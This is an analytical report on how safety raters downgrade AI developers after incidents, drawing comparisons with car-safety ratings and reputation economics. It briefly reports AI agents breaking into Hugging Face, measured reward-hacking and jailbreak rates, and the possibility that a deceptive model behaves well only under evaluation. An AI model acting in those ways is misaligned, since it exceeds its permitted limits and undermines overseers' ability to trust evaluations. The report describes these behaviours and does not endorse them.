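# Public downgrading of AI developers' safety ratings after incidents

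## What is a public safety downgrade, and how does it put pressure on a company?

A public safety downgrade happens when a rater, the body that sets and publishes a safety rating, publicly lowers the rating of a product or company. A safety rating, or grade, is a published judgement, on a fixed scale, of how safe a product is or how well a company manages risk. The scale may use stars, letters or points, or it may be a single award that a product either has or lacks. The rater may be a government agency, a charity or an institute with industry funding. Cars, restaurants and nursing homes carry such ratings, and several organisations now publish them for AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models.

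In AI, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or goes beyond what its operators permitted. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rater makes an incident-triggered downgrade when it lowers a grade because of such an event, without waiting for the next regular edition of its ratings.

A downgrade causes a company losses only through its counterparties, the people and firms who deal with it by choice: customers, investors, lenders, insurers, employees and suppliers. If they buy less, charge more or go to work elsewhere because they now think worse of the firm, it suffers a reputational sanction. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argued that better assessments of developers could inform such choices by users, employees and investors. Third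 parties are people whom a firm harms without having any dealings with them. A pedestrian hit by a car, for example, is a third party to the carmaker and has no purchase to withhold.

A regulator can use its legal powers to set a fine, make a manufacturer fix products it has already sold, or stop a company from operating by withdrawing its licence. After a downgrade, the product can stay on sale and the company owes nothing, so the size of the penalty depends on how many people care about the rating. The same agency can have both legal powers and public ratings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, has run a five-star rating programme since 1978. Carmakers covet its ratings, and the programme is separate from the agency's mandatory standards, as the Miami Herald noted. In 2026 NHTSA praised Tesla's Model Y for passing its new driver-assistance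 tests while also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which, The Next Web (2026) pointed out, those tests do not assess.

Bad press can hurt a company more than a downgrade, but a rater can promise to restore the grade once the company has fixed the fault. Editors don't promise to withdraw a critical article after a fix.

### From incident to repair

When a rater learns of an incident and attributes it to a firm or its product, it lowers the grade and publishes the change. Those who do business with the firm notice and act on the downgrade. The firm then repairs the fault, and the rater checks the repair and restores the grade.

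A rater can't downgrade a developer over an incident it hasn't heard about, and sometimes only the developer knows. Avin and colleagues observed that the prospect of reputational harm discourages a developer from sharing its incidents, especially if it can't trust competitors to share theirs.

To attribute an incident to a product, the rater must establish that the incident happened, that it would happen again under similar conditions, and that the cause lies in the product rather than in how somebody used or tested it. A company that can plausibly blame the test can do that instead of fixing the product. Even after the rater attributes the incident to the product, a coarse scale may not allow the grade to change, and a rater with no written rule for downgrades after incidents may wait until the next edition.

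Customers and investors will react to a downgrade only if they see the new grade when making a decision, care about what it measures, and have an alternative to the company. But managers who expect such a reaction may order a fix the same day, in which case the downgrade will have worked without any lost sales for an outsider to find.

The repair must also be possible, and cheaper than living with the low grade. Suppose the lower grade costs the firm *L* a month and a repair would cut short its stay there by *T* months. On the rating's account alone, a repair at cost *C* pays when

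$$C < L \times T$$

The rater controls much of *T*. If nobody retests until next year's edition, a repair made today gains the firm little. If the rater never retests, *T* is zero and the downgrade gives the firm no reason to repair. It is also a mistake for the rater to restore the grade on a promise, because the firm can then regain its grade without making the repair.

A rating scheme works only if every step does. If six of the steps (learning, attributing, publishing, noticing, acting and repairing) each succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole scheme would succeed about one time in four. The figures are only illustrative, and real steps are not independent, but a scheme can fail more often than not even when each step looks reliable.

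### Kinds of grade and kinds of change

Grades change either on a schedule or in response to an incident. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit, surveys its members each year about their cars' reliability. In February 2019 it used survey data to withdraw its recommendation from six cars, including the Tesla Model 3, whose owners had complained of loose body trim and glass defects (Consumer Reports, 2019). A scheduled change like this draws on many cases, not a single event, but comes late. A change made after an incident comes sooner but relies heavily on one case, which may be unrepresentative.

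A grade can also apply to a single model or to a whole company. In the same announcement, Consumer Reports moved Tesla down eleven places in its ranking of car brands, partly because of the Model 3. A model grade helps people choose between products and focuses the firm on the faulty one. A company grade counts one product's fault against everything the firm sells, so the firm has more to lose, but the reason for the downgrade is less clear. Avin and colleagues drew on research on trust that makes a related distinction. It finds that people trust an artefact for its competence and reliability, while trust in an institution also depends on its motives and integrity. An incident may justify a lower grade for the model without settling whether the company behaved badly.

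Ratings also differ in whether they grade results or practices. A stopping distance is a result, while having a written emergency plan is a practice, and a rater can give credit for the plan without knowing whether it would work. This matters for downgrades because an incident is primarily a bad result. A rater who grades only practices may have no criterion that covers the incident, unless it also exposes a broken commitment or a missing procedure.

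### The Tesla Model 3, 2018 and 2021

On 21 May 2018 Consumer Reports declined to recommend the Model 3, Tesla's new mass-market electric car. The car had taken 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup and 25 feet more than Tesla's larger Model X. Tesla replied that its own tests averaged 133 feet on the same tyres. It also said that road surface, temperature and past driving affect the result, according to The Auto Channel's *Tesla Model 3 Falls Short of a Consumer Report Recommendation* (2018).

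The testers' first stop had taken only 131 feet, Green Car Reports recounted, but they could not repeat it, even after letting the brakes cool overnight. They then borrowed a second Model 3 from a private owner and got almost identical results, which made it harder to blame the result on a fault in one car. Jake Fisher, the magazine's director of auto testing, said that without the braking problem, the car could have earned a recommendation despite its stiff ride and awkward touchscreen.

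Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a fix on Twitter that night and spoke to Fisher by telephone the next evening. According to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 braking* (2018), he said that Tesla's engineers attributed the long stops to the calibration of the braking control system and planned to send the cars new software over the air that weekend. After the update, the test car stopped in 133 feet. Musk had promised the best braking in the class, but Consumer Reports judged this distance typical for a compact luxury car. The car's overall score rose from 72 to 77 out of 100, by Green Car Reports' account, and Consumer Reports recommended the car on 30 May, nine days after its first verdict.

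The episode was not a downgrade, because Consumer Reports had withheld a recommendation, not withdrawn one. It did not follow an accident either, since the testers found the fault on their own track. It does show the later links of the chain happening very quickly, but Tesla's motive is harder to establish than the dates. Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm that was optimistic about Tesla, noted at the time that the company had more demand for the Model 3 than it could supply, so a few lost buyers would hardly have mattered that month. Fox Business' *Tesla Model 3 now a Consumer Reports 'pick' after braking improved* reported that Tesla's shares closed almost 3% up on the day of the recommendation, but that figure is not adjusted for the movement of the wider market. Concern for the brand or embarrassment would explain the hurry just as well as fear of lost sales. The repair was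 also cheap, so Tesla may have needed little pressure to make it.

The events of 2021 were a true downgrade. In late May Tesla announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would do without radar and rely on cameras. NHTSA then removed its check marks for forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two automatic braking functions from cars built on or after 27 April. Consumer Reports took away the Model 3's "Top Pick" status and cut its score from 78 to 75, though the car remained "recommended". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, withdrew its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, from the cars without radar. Cars with radar kept it, as Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, reported. (Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* has the award going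 from cars built *before* 1 May, which looks like a slip.)

None of the three raters had found the camera system to be worse. NHTSA said it had no test results for the change, and Fisher told CNN, in a report carried by WRAL TechWire, that he could not judge whether the new design was better or worse. He also said that Consumer Reports had acted on NHTSA's change, not on its own testing. A buyer who saw three raters withdraw marks within days might have counted three pieces of evidence against the car, although all three withdrawals stemmed from the same lack of test results.

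Tesla also knew before making the change that it could lose the award for a while. It had told IIHS about its plans, and IIHS had answered that it would have to test the new system before extending the award. Tesla went ahead anyway. Fisher wondered whether a parts shortage was the reason.

IIHS tested a camera-only Model 3 in June and gave it the same ratings as the radar version. It rated the car superior, the top mark, for avoiding other vehicles and advanced, one step lower, for avoiding pedestrians. By 29 June both IIHS and Consumer Reports had restored their marks. They did so because a missing test had been completed, and neither credited the change to a repair. NHTSA's website still listed collision warning and automatic braking as unavailable that day. How long a car goes without a mark can depend as much on the rater's testing queue as on the manufacturer. IIHS (2021) had to test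 the Model Y, which has a similar camera system, before giving it its own Top Safety Pick+ on 21 December.

### Why software faults suit the mechanism

The braking fault of 2018 met nearly all of the chain's requirements. The testers could measure it in feet and reproduce it on a second car. Tesla could correct it with a software update sent to cars already on the road, and Consumer Reports could then repeat the identical test. By contrast, Tesla could not fix the loose trim and glass defects of 2019 over the air, and Consumer Reports needed another round of its owner survey to see any improvement. The Model 3 regained its recommendation that November, about nine months after losing it, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Model 3 and S are (once again) recommended by 'Consumer Reports'* (2019).

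Software updates can improve a grade long after news coverage ends. By December 2021, an update had raised the camera-only Model 3's pedestrian rating to superior too. IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* shows that in the 25-mile-per-hour test with a child crossing, the radar car slowed by only 5 miles per hour before impact, while the later camera-only car avoided the collision.

An update can also make a rated product worse overnight. In 2018, some Tesla owners lost automatic emergency braking for more than a day after an update, according to Consumer Reports. It also reported that IIHS and NHTSA usually change their scores when a new test comes in or a manufacturer redesigns a car for a new model year. Tesla doesn't wait for a new model year to change its cars. A rating for this kind of product applies to only one version, so the rater has to keep track of versions. NHTSA handled this in 2021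 by splitting its Model 3 listing into an "Earlier Release" and a "Later Release" (Gilboy, 2021, *NHTSA Downgrades Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Ratings After Tesla Removes Radar*).

Like the car with updatable brakes, some AI models can be fixed after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways a developer can respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous: block particular users, limit how often anyone can call the model, filter its outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. A developer can apply most of these measures quickly and restore service once it has repaired the model. But they all depend on the developer controlling access. Once anyone can download the model, the restrictions become largely unenforceable, and a lower grade would press the company to fix a model it no longer controls.

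Retesting an AI model is also harder than retesting a car. Consumer Reports could measure a distance and compare it with a rival car's, whereas O'Brien and colleagues thought it was unclear how to assess deployed models for the less acute risks. They also suggested that a deceptive model might recognise an evaluation and behave well during it. A rater could then restore the grade of a model that still had the fault.

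## Who grades AI developers today, and has any grade fallen after an incident?

Several organisations now grade AI developers or publish safety scores for their models. Some grades have fallen since 2024, but no rater appears to have lowered one because of a specific incident. Raters published the lower grades in scheduled editions of their ratings. Changes in company policy, rating methods and reviewers explain most of the drops better than incidents do.

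### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest scheme is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. It publishes the Index about twice a year and grades whole companies, nine of them in the July 2026 edition. That edition has 37 indicators, each a topic on which staff collect facts about every company, in six domains:

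- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, both in-house and by outsiders.
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), privacy, watermarking, military use and the company's record of incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4): the policies in which a company sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous.
- Existential safety (4): plans, monitoring and research for keeping control of far more capable systems.
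- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): published documents, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying on regulation.

Most of the evidence is public and comes from companies' own documents, benchmark results and news reports. The Future of Life Institute also sends each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

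A panel of seven academics and governance specialists then reads the evidence. Reviewers grade each company from A to F in the domains they know, against an absolute standard, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The letters convert to points: 4.0 for an A, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, 0.7 for a D- and nothing for an F. If reviewer *r* gives a company *g* points in domain *d*, and *n* reviewers grade that domain, the overall score is

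$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{rd}\right)$$

The score then becomes a letter grade again. The published figures fit a rule that gives each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches, so 2.30 earns a C+ and 2.29 a C.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
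| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
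| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Some of these swings are large and follow no obvious event. Zhipu AI lost half a point between the first two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, while the institute cut its indicators from 42 to 33. It regained the half point in the third edition (2025), in which reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese regulation requires.

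The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator called "Major Safety Incidents & Response", which covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm and how the company responded. Until 2026, reviewers had no sheet of evidence on each company's incidents, but they had already raised such harm in December 2025, when they urged OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims.

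Even now, incidents can do little to change the overall grade. If reviewers weighed the nine current-harms indicators equally, the incident record would make up one fifty-fourth of the total, and a drop from A to F on it would lower a company's overall score by 0.07 points. Reviewers may give it far more weight, but they don't have to, and the institute doesn't publish scores for single indicators. The method also doesn't provide for changing a grade between editions.

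### Narrower schemes

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades companies' published safety frameworks on how well they identify risks, set thresholds, plan countermeasures and assign responsibility. Because it grades practices rather than results, an incident would rarely affect a rating. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its own safety-frameworks domain, but its own panel decides the grades. If a company weakens its framework, both ratings may fall, but they would not be two independent findings.

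Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. It has appeared three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Because the index measures disclosure, a developer could cause a disaster and keep a high score if it published the right documents. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They also revised the indicators and changed the set of companies, so the fall reflects both less disclosure and a different test.

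Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises parents, rates individual products for their risk to children and teenagers, on a scale from minimal to unacceptable. It does its own testing and has no fixed schedule, so it could respond to an incident more easily than the other raters. In January 2026, while xAI was being criticised over sexualised images, Common Sense Media published a harsh assessment of the company's chatbot, Grok, but this was a new assessment rather than a downgrade.

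Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the newest scheme, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It rates models rather than companies. Gray Swan's researchers write their own benchmarks, keep the test items private to keep them out of training data, and test each new release. The tracker launched with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. One benchmark measures how often a single attempt at a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, obtains help with chemical weapons. Attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that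 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had the worst results.

Gray Swan's tracker ties each score to one release, which solves the version problem that Tesla's updates posed for car raters. But its front page shows no overall grade, and real-world incidents do not count toward any score. An incident could prompt researchers to write a new benchmark, and a model could do badly on it, but this would be slower than a downgrade and harder for customers to notice.

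Sustainalytics, a Morningstar company, rates firms for investors on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risk. It rated Anthropic as high risk as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, Lupu reported in *Sustainalytics* (2026).

### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. That drop of 0.03 took OpenAI below the 2.30 cutoff between a C+ and a C. Google DeepMind's score fell further, by 0.07, but it kept its C because it didn't cross a cutoff. If the institute had rounded each score to the nearest letter grade, OpenAI would have received a C+ both times. The institute's report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in the text of its results section.

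Very little disagreement can produce a change of this size. Suppose that five reviewers graded each domain, making thirty grades in all. (The real number varies because not every reviewer grades every domain.) If one reviewer marks OpenAI one notch lower in one domain, such as a B- instead of a B, the overall score drops by about 0.3/30 = 0.01. Three such notches would account for the entire fall.

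The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a proper margin of error. But if reviewers' marks in a domain had a standard deviation of half a point, and their disagreements were independent, the standard error of one overall score would be

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.09$$

and that of the difference between two editions about 0.13. OpenAI's fall is less than a quarter of that. These inputs are guesses. Six reviewers sat on both panels, and any constant harshness of theirs would cancel out, which makes the true error smaller. Against that, two reviewers left and one joined, and a newcomer's standards can shift every company's score at once.

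Scores fell for seven of the eight companies graded in both editions, and the average change across all eight was minus 0.16. OpenAI did better than most. The panel may have become stricter, or the industry may have become worse. Reviewers believed the industry had become worse, and they criticised four leading developers for weakening their pledges to pause.

The domain grades are more informative about incidents than the overall score.

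| Domain | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | D → D- | D → D+ |
| Current harms | C- → C | F → F | D+ → D- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → C+ | D+ → D | D+ → C- |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | C+ → C | D → F | D → D+ |
| Information sharing | B → B- | C → D | D- → D+ |
| Overall score, Winter 2025 → Summer 2026 | 2.31 → 2.28 | 1.17 → 0.65 | 1.10 → 1.32 |

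OpenAI's grade for current harms rose, so it can't have caused the fall in the company's overall grade. This edition was the first to include an incident record, and OpenAI's listed wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT's conversations with users who later died. It also covered the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Months before the shooting, OpenAI employees had reportedly recommended warning the police about the attacker's conversations, but the company only banned the account. Reviewers held such cases against OpenAI, and its grade for current harms might have risen further without them.

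The grades that fell were for risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic also dropped from B to C+ in risk assessment, which suggests a common cause. The reviewers' complaints were about conduct and disclosure. In risk assessment, they complained that no company had tested how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had obtained an independent review of its evaluations. In the other two domains, they thought OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy and objected to its shifting positions on state AI laws.

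### xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI looks like a better candidate for a fall after an incident. In January 2026 Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X, by one count of a single day. Researchers put the total at some three million sexualised images in under two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. Six months later xAI's overall grade dropped from D to F, and the company from fourth place to seventh.

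However, xAI already had an F, the lowest grade, for current harms in December. Its underlying score in that domain could still have fallen, since an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. But the domain counts for one-sixth of the total, so even a fall across that whole range would have accounted for at most 0.12 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost. With those 0.12 points restored, xAI would have scored 0.77, which is a D-, so the images may have made the difference between a D- and an F. It would still have come seventh, behind Alibaba Cloud on 0.87.

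Most of the drop in xAI's score came in governance and information sharing. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not return the institute's survey, which is one of the indicators for information sharing. Reviewers also found no whistleblower policy and thought that xAI's risk testing had serious gaps. Disgust at the images may have lowered their marks in these domains too, but the published comments don't show it. The change of rank slightly exaggerates the fall, because only 0.19 points separated fourth and eighth place in December.

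DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI's, without a new incident. The most serious failure in its incident record, a database that it left open to anyone on the internet, dated from early 2025.

Harm may well have lowered one of Meta's grades. Its mark for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer called the company notorious for problems with children's safety, citing a New Mexico jury's finding that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. That finding cost Meta $375 million, but the company had tried to keep its AI chatbots out of the trial. Reviewers were also grading a different model, with military work as a new indicator, so the case is suggestive at best. Meta's overall grade, which averages six domains, rose from D to D+, moving it from sixth place to fourth.

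### SaferAI's lower scores in July 2025

Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings than in October 2024. Anthropic still came first, with 35%, and Google DeepMind got 20%. According to TIME's *Top AI Firms Fall Short on Safety, New Studies Find* (2025), SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, criticised Anthropic for removing commitments on insider threats from its framework shortly before releasing its Claude 4 models. He criticised Google DeepMind for a lack of firm commitments and for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information. SaferAI also said that some of the difference came from its method becoming more detailed.

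Policy and method therefore explain both falls without any incident. The rating worked as its designers intended, since SaferAI grades documents and Anthropic had weakened one. Panels with more discretion are less predictable. In 2026 one of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-.

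### The incidents of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition of its Index on 3 June and published the grades in July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, too late to affect OpenAI's grade. A customer who looked up the grade in August would have seen a July date and might easily have assumed that the grade took the attack into account. The institute does give the cut-off date on the Index's web page, in a note under the key findings.

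That page lists four editions, the latest from Summer 2026. The third came out in December 2025 and used evidence up to 8 November. If the next edition keeps to that timetable, the panel will respond to the Hugging Face attack about five months after it happened, in a grade that also reflects everything else OpenAI did in the meantime. Readers will have trouble telling how much the attack lowered the grade.

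They may also have trouble noticing a lower grade. OpenAI's in July appeared as a small downward arrow in a table, while the first key finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top". An AFP story, carried as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, reported xAI's drop in rank but not OpenAI's lower grade. It also confused two Chinese companies, putting DeepSeek in fifth place instead of Z.ai.

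### What developers said and did

Mistral, the French developer that came last in July, told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing AI. It makes models that users can download and modify, whereas the three top companies keep their best models closed. The objection is partly fair, because several indicators give credit for the kind of control that a developer gives up when it releases a model for download. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and the panel marked Mistral down for having neither. Z.ai also releases its best models for download, and it scored 0.88 to Mistral's 0.33. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer, NDTV reported.

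Other developers have mostly dismissed the grades. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety as its models advanced, and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Neither company announced changes to address its grade.

The clearest case of a rating that led to a fix involves Common Sense Media. In September 2025 it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for under-13s and teenagers as high risk. Google disputed parts of the assessment and suspected that the testers had used features not open to minors. But TechCrunch's *Google Gemini dubbed 'high risk' for kids and teens in new safety assessment* (2025) reported that Google also admitted some of Gemini's answers had not been working as intended and said it had added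 safeguards. As with the Model 3's brakes in 2018, testers had found a specific fault in one product, and the maker could correct it in software. This was not a downgrade either, and the only evidence of the fix is Google's own account.

Raters have also persuaded companies to publish more. For the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to report on themselves. On average, each company released previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, after the previous edition had recommended that it do so, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. This grade is hard to separate from the behaviour, because the institute rewards companies for answering the survey.

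Anthropic's whistleblower policy is a more substantial change. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that the company had shared details of the policy and promised a public version, which it had published by June 2026. The institute had been asking for this, but California had meanwhile passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI that includes whistleblower protections, so either could have been the reason.

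xAI and OpenAI made changes after real incidents under pressure from the press and public officials, months before the panel's grades came out, so the Index did not prompt them. xAI announced limits on editing pictures of real people on 15 January 2026, within two weeks of blaming its users for the images, though reporters found that the separate Grok app still allowed such editing. OpenAI apologised after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Progress has been slower on the matters that the panel raises in every edition. In December 2025 it asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to replace vague risk thresholds with measurable ones, and it repeated the request to all three in July 2026.

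## When do markets punish a company for causing harm?

Economists studying share prices have found that companies that cheat or harm their own customers and investors tend to lose far more in market value than they pay in fines, while those that harm outsiders usually lose little beyond what the law makes them pay. This difference matters for AI because the victims of an incident may never have used the developer's products. The theory behind it starts with the simpler question of why a firm would keep promises that no court could enforce.

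### The profit that a company stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without enforceable contracts. In this market, buyers can't tell before buying whether a product exceeds some minimum quality, and managers care only about money. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear of it and never buy from that firm again.

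Even if buyers told each other everything they learned about a firm, firms in a perfectly competitive market would cheat. Competition has pushed the price down to cost, so an honest firm has no extra profit on future sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality.

Prices above cost can solve the problem. Suppose that an honest firm earns an extra profit of $\pi_h$ in every period, that a cheat earns $\pi_c$ once and then nothing, and that the interest rate per period is $r$. Honest trade is worth $\pi_h/r$ today and cheating is worth $\pi_c/(1+r)$, so the firm stays honest if

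$$\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_h} < \frac{1+r}{r}$$

At 5% interest, the right-hand side is 21. A firm that earns an extra $10 million a year honestly would have to make more than $210 million from one year of cheating for the cheating to be profitable. But a period in this model lasts as long as the product does, because customers can punish the firm only when they would have bought again. If they replace the product every ten years, 5% a year compounds to 63% a period, and cheating is profitable once it brings in more than 2.6 times the honest profit. Customers with a monthly subscription can leave much sooner.

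Klein and Leffler compared the extra profit to protection money that customers pay for good quality. Firms compete for this profit by spending on advertising, signs and other things that lose their value if the firm loses its good reputation, so the spending works like collateral. A firm with growing sales has more to lose than one with flat sales, so a smaller profit margin is enough to keep it honest.

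The threat weakens if customers talk to each other less, if they forget, or if new ones keep arriving who never heard about the cheating. It fails if everyone knows when the firm will close. In its last period the firm has no future sales to protect, so it cheats. Customers expect this and pay only for minimum quality in that period, so the firm has nothing to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This doesn't happen if the closing date is uncertain. AI developers have no closing date, but a developer that expects one company to win the whole market may care just as little about its reputation after that.

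### The deterrence condition

Real customers don't always find out. Suppose that cutting a corner saves a company *c* and raises the chance of a visible incident by *q*, and that each visible incident costs it *L* in lost business, counted over all the years that the loss lasts. A company that cares only about money will take the precaution if

$$q \times L \geq c$$

Klein and Leffler's model is the special case in which customers always find out, so *q* is 1 and *L* is the value of all future profit.

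In an invented example, a developer could save $20 million by skipping a round of safety tests. Skipping them would raise its chance of a visible incident from 2% to 6%, so *q*, the increase, is 0.04. The tests pay for themselves only if an incident would cost the developer at least $500 million ($20 million divided by 0.04).

| Situation | *q* | *L* plus any fine | Expected loss avoided | Worth $20 million? |
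|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers react weakly | 0.04 | $300 million | $12 million | No |
| Customers react strongly | 0.04 | $800 million | $32 million | Yes |
| Customers react strongly, but half of incidents stay hidden | 0.02 | $800 million | $16 million | No |
| Customers react weakly, and a court adds a $200 million fine | 0.04 | $500 million | $20 million | Just |

A downgrade can raise *L* by telling customers about an incident that they would have missed or dismissed. It doesn't raise *q* unless the rater also uncovers incidents that would have stayed hidden. If the precaution barely changes the risk, *q* is close to zero and developers won't take the precaution even when *L* is very large. This is a reason for raters to be careful about which incidents they punish, because a developer can't do much about an accident that good practice would not have prevented.

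*L* is also capped, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the example, a start-up worth $400 million would skip the tests however harshly its customers reacted.

The condition does not include harm to victims. If each incident did $2 billion of damage to strangers, $20 million of tests would prevent $80 million of expected harm, but a developer whose customers react weakly to incidents would still skip them.

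### When the reputation is already gone

How much a company can lose depends on how good its reputation was before the incident. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm that chooses how much to invest in quality, and defines its reputation as the market's belief about that quality. Quality changes slowly because it reflects past investment. The firm's incentive to invest depends on the kind of news the market learns from.

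If customers learn from bad news, such as accidents, the incentive rises with reputation, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn showed. Investment pays by preventing accidents, and an accident costs most to a firm that people trust. The testing example gives a rough idea of this. Suppose that a perfect reputation is worth $1 billion, that a weaker one is worth proportionately less, and that an incident destroys whatever there is. If the market puts the probability that the developer is careful at *p*, then *L* is $1 billion × *p*, and the tests pay only if

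$$0.04 \times 1{,}000 \times p \geq 20, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \geq 0.5$$

A developer runs the tests only if its reputation is above that cutoff. Customers can work this out, so they have no reason to think better of a developer that has fallen below the cutoff, and it may stay there. Two firms that started out alike can end up with very different reputations because one had an early accident. The full model has a range of possible cutoffs, so a rater can't use the theory to determine how far a firm's reputation must fall before it stops testing.

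The pattern reverses with good news. If the market learns from successes, a firm with a poor reputation gains the most from one, so it has the most reason to invest, while a trusted firm has less reason to. A retest that restores a lost grade is good news of this kind, so a rater that rarely retests gives the least encouragement to the companies it marked lowest. A letter scale has a similar problem at the bottom, because the rater cannot lower the grade of a company that already has an F, as xAI did for current harms.

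Some evidence suggests that sellers on eBay, where buyers leave public feedback, give up after a first negative rating. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers' histories and found that a typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. At that rate of decline, sales would halve in a little over eight weeks. Later negative ratings came 25% faster than the first and had much less effect.

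A 2004 version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* explained the faster arrival of further negative ratings with a model in which the seller makes less effort after the first one because, as in the bad-news case, he has less reputation left to protect. But buyers may also complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint against him. Or the seller may have begun to neglect his business before the first negative rating, in which case sales could have fallen and complaints increased without any buyer reacting to the rating.

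Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers attracted more negative feedback than usual just before they left, as Klein and Leffler's last-period problem would predict. The 2004 model allowed for sellers who return under a new identity. A large AI developer can't easily do the same, but it can withdraw a badly rated model and release an unrated successor.

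eBay is also an easy setting for a reputation to work in. Buyers see the feedback at the moment of purchase, it comes from people who bought from that seller, and another seller is usually a click away. The drop in sales is better read as what a rating can do under good conditions than as a forecast for AI developers.

### How event studies measure the penalty

For larger companies, researchers mostly look at share prices. An event study measures how far a share price moved on a piece of news, beyond what the market's movement would predict. If a firm's shares return *R* on the day of the news and the market returns $R_m$, the abnormal return is

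$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the shares usually move with the market. Researchers multiply the abnormal fall by the firm's value before the news, then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs. They attribute what is left to reputation.

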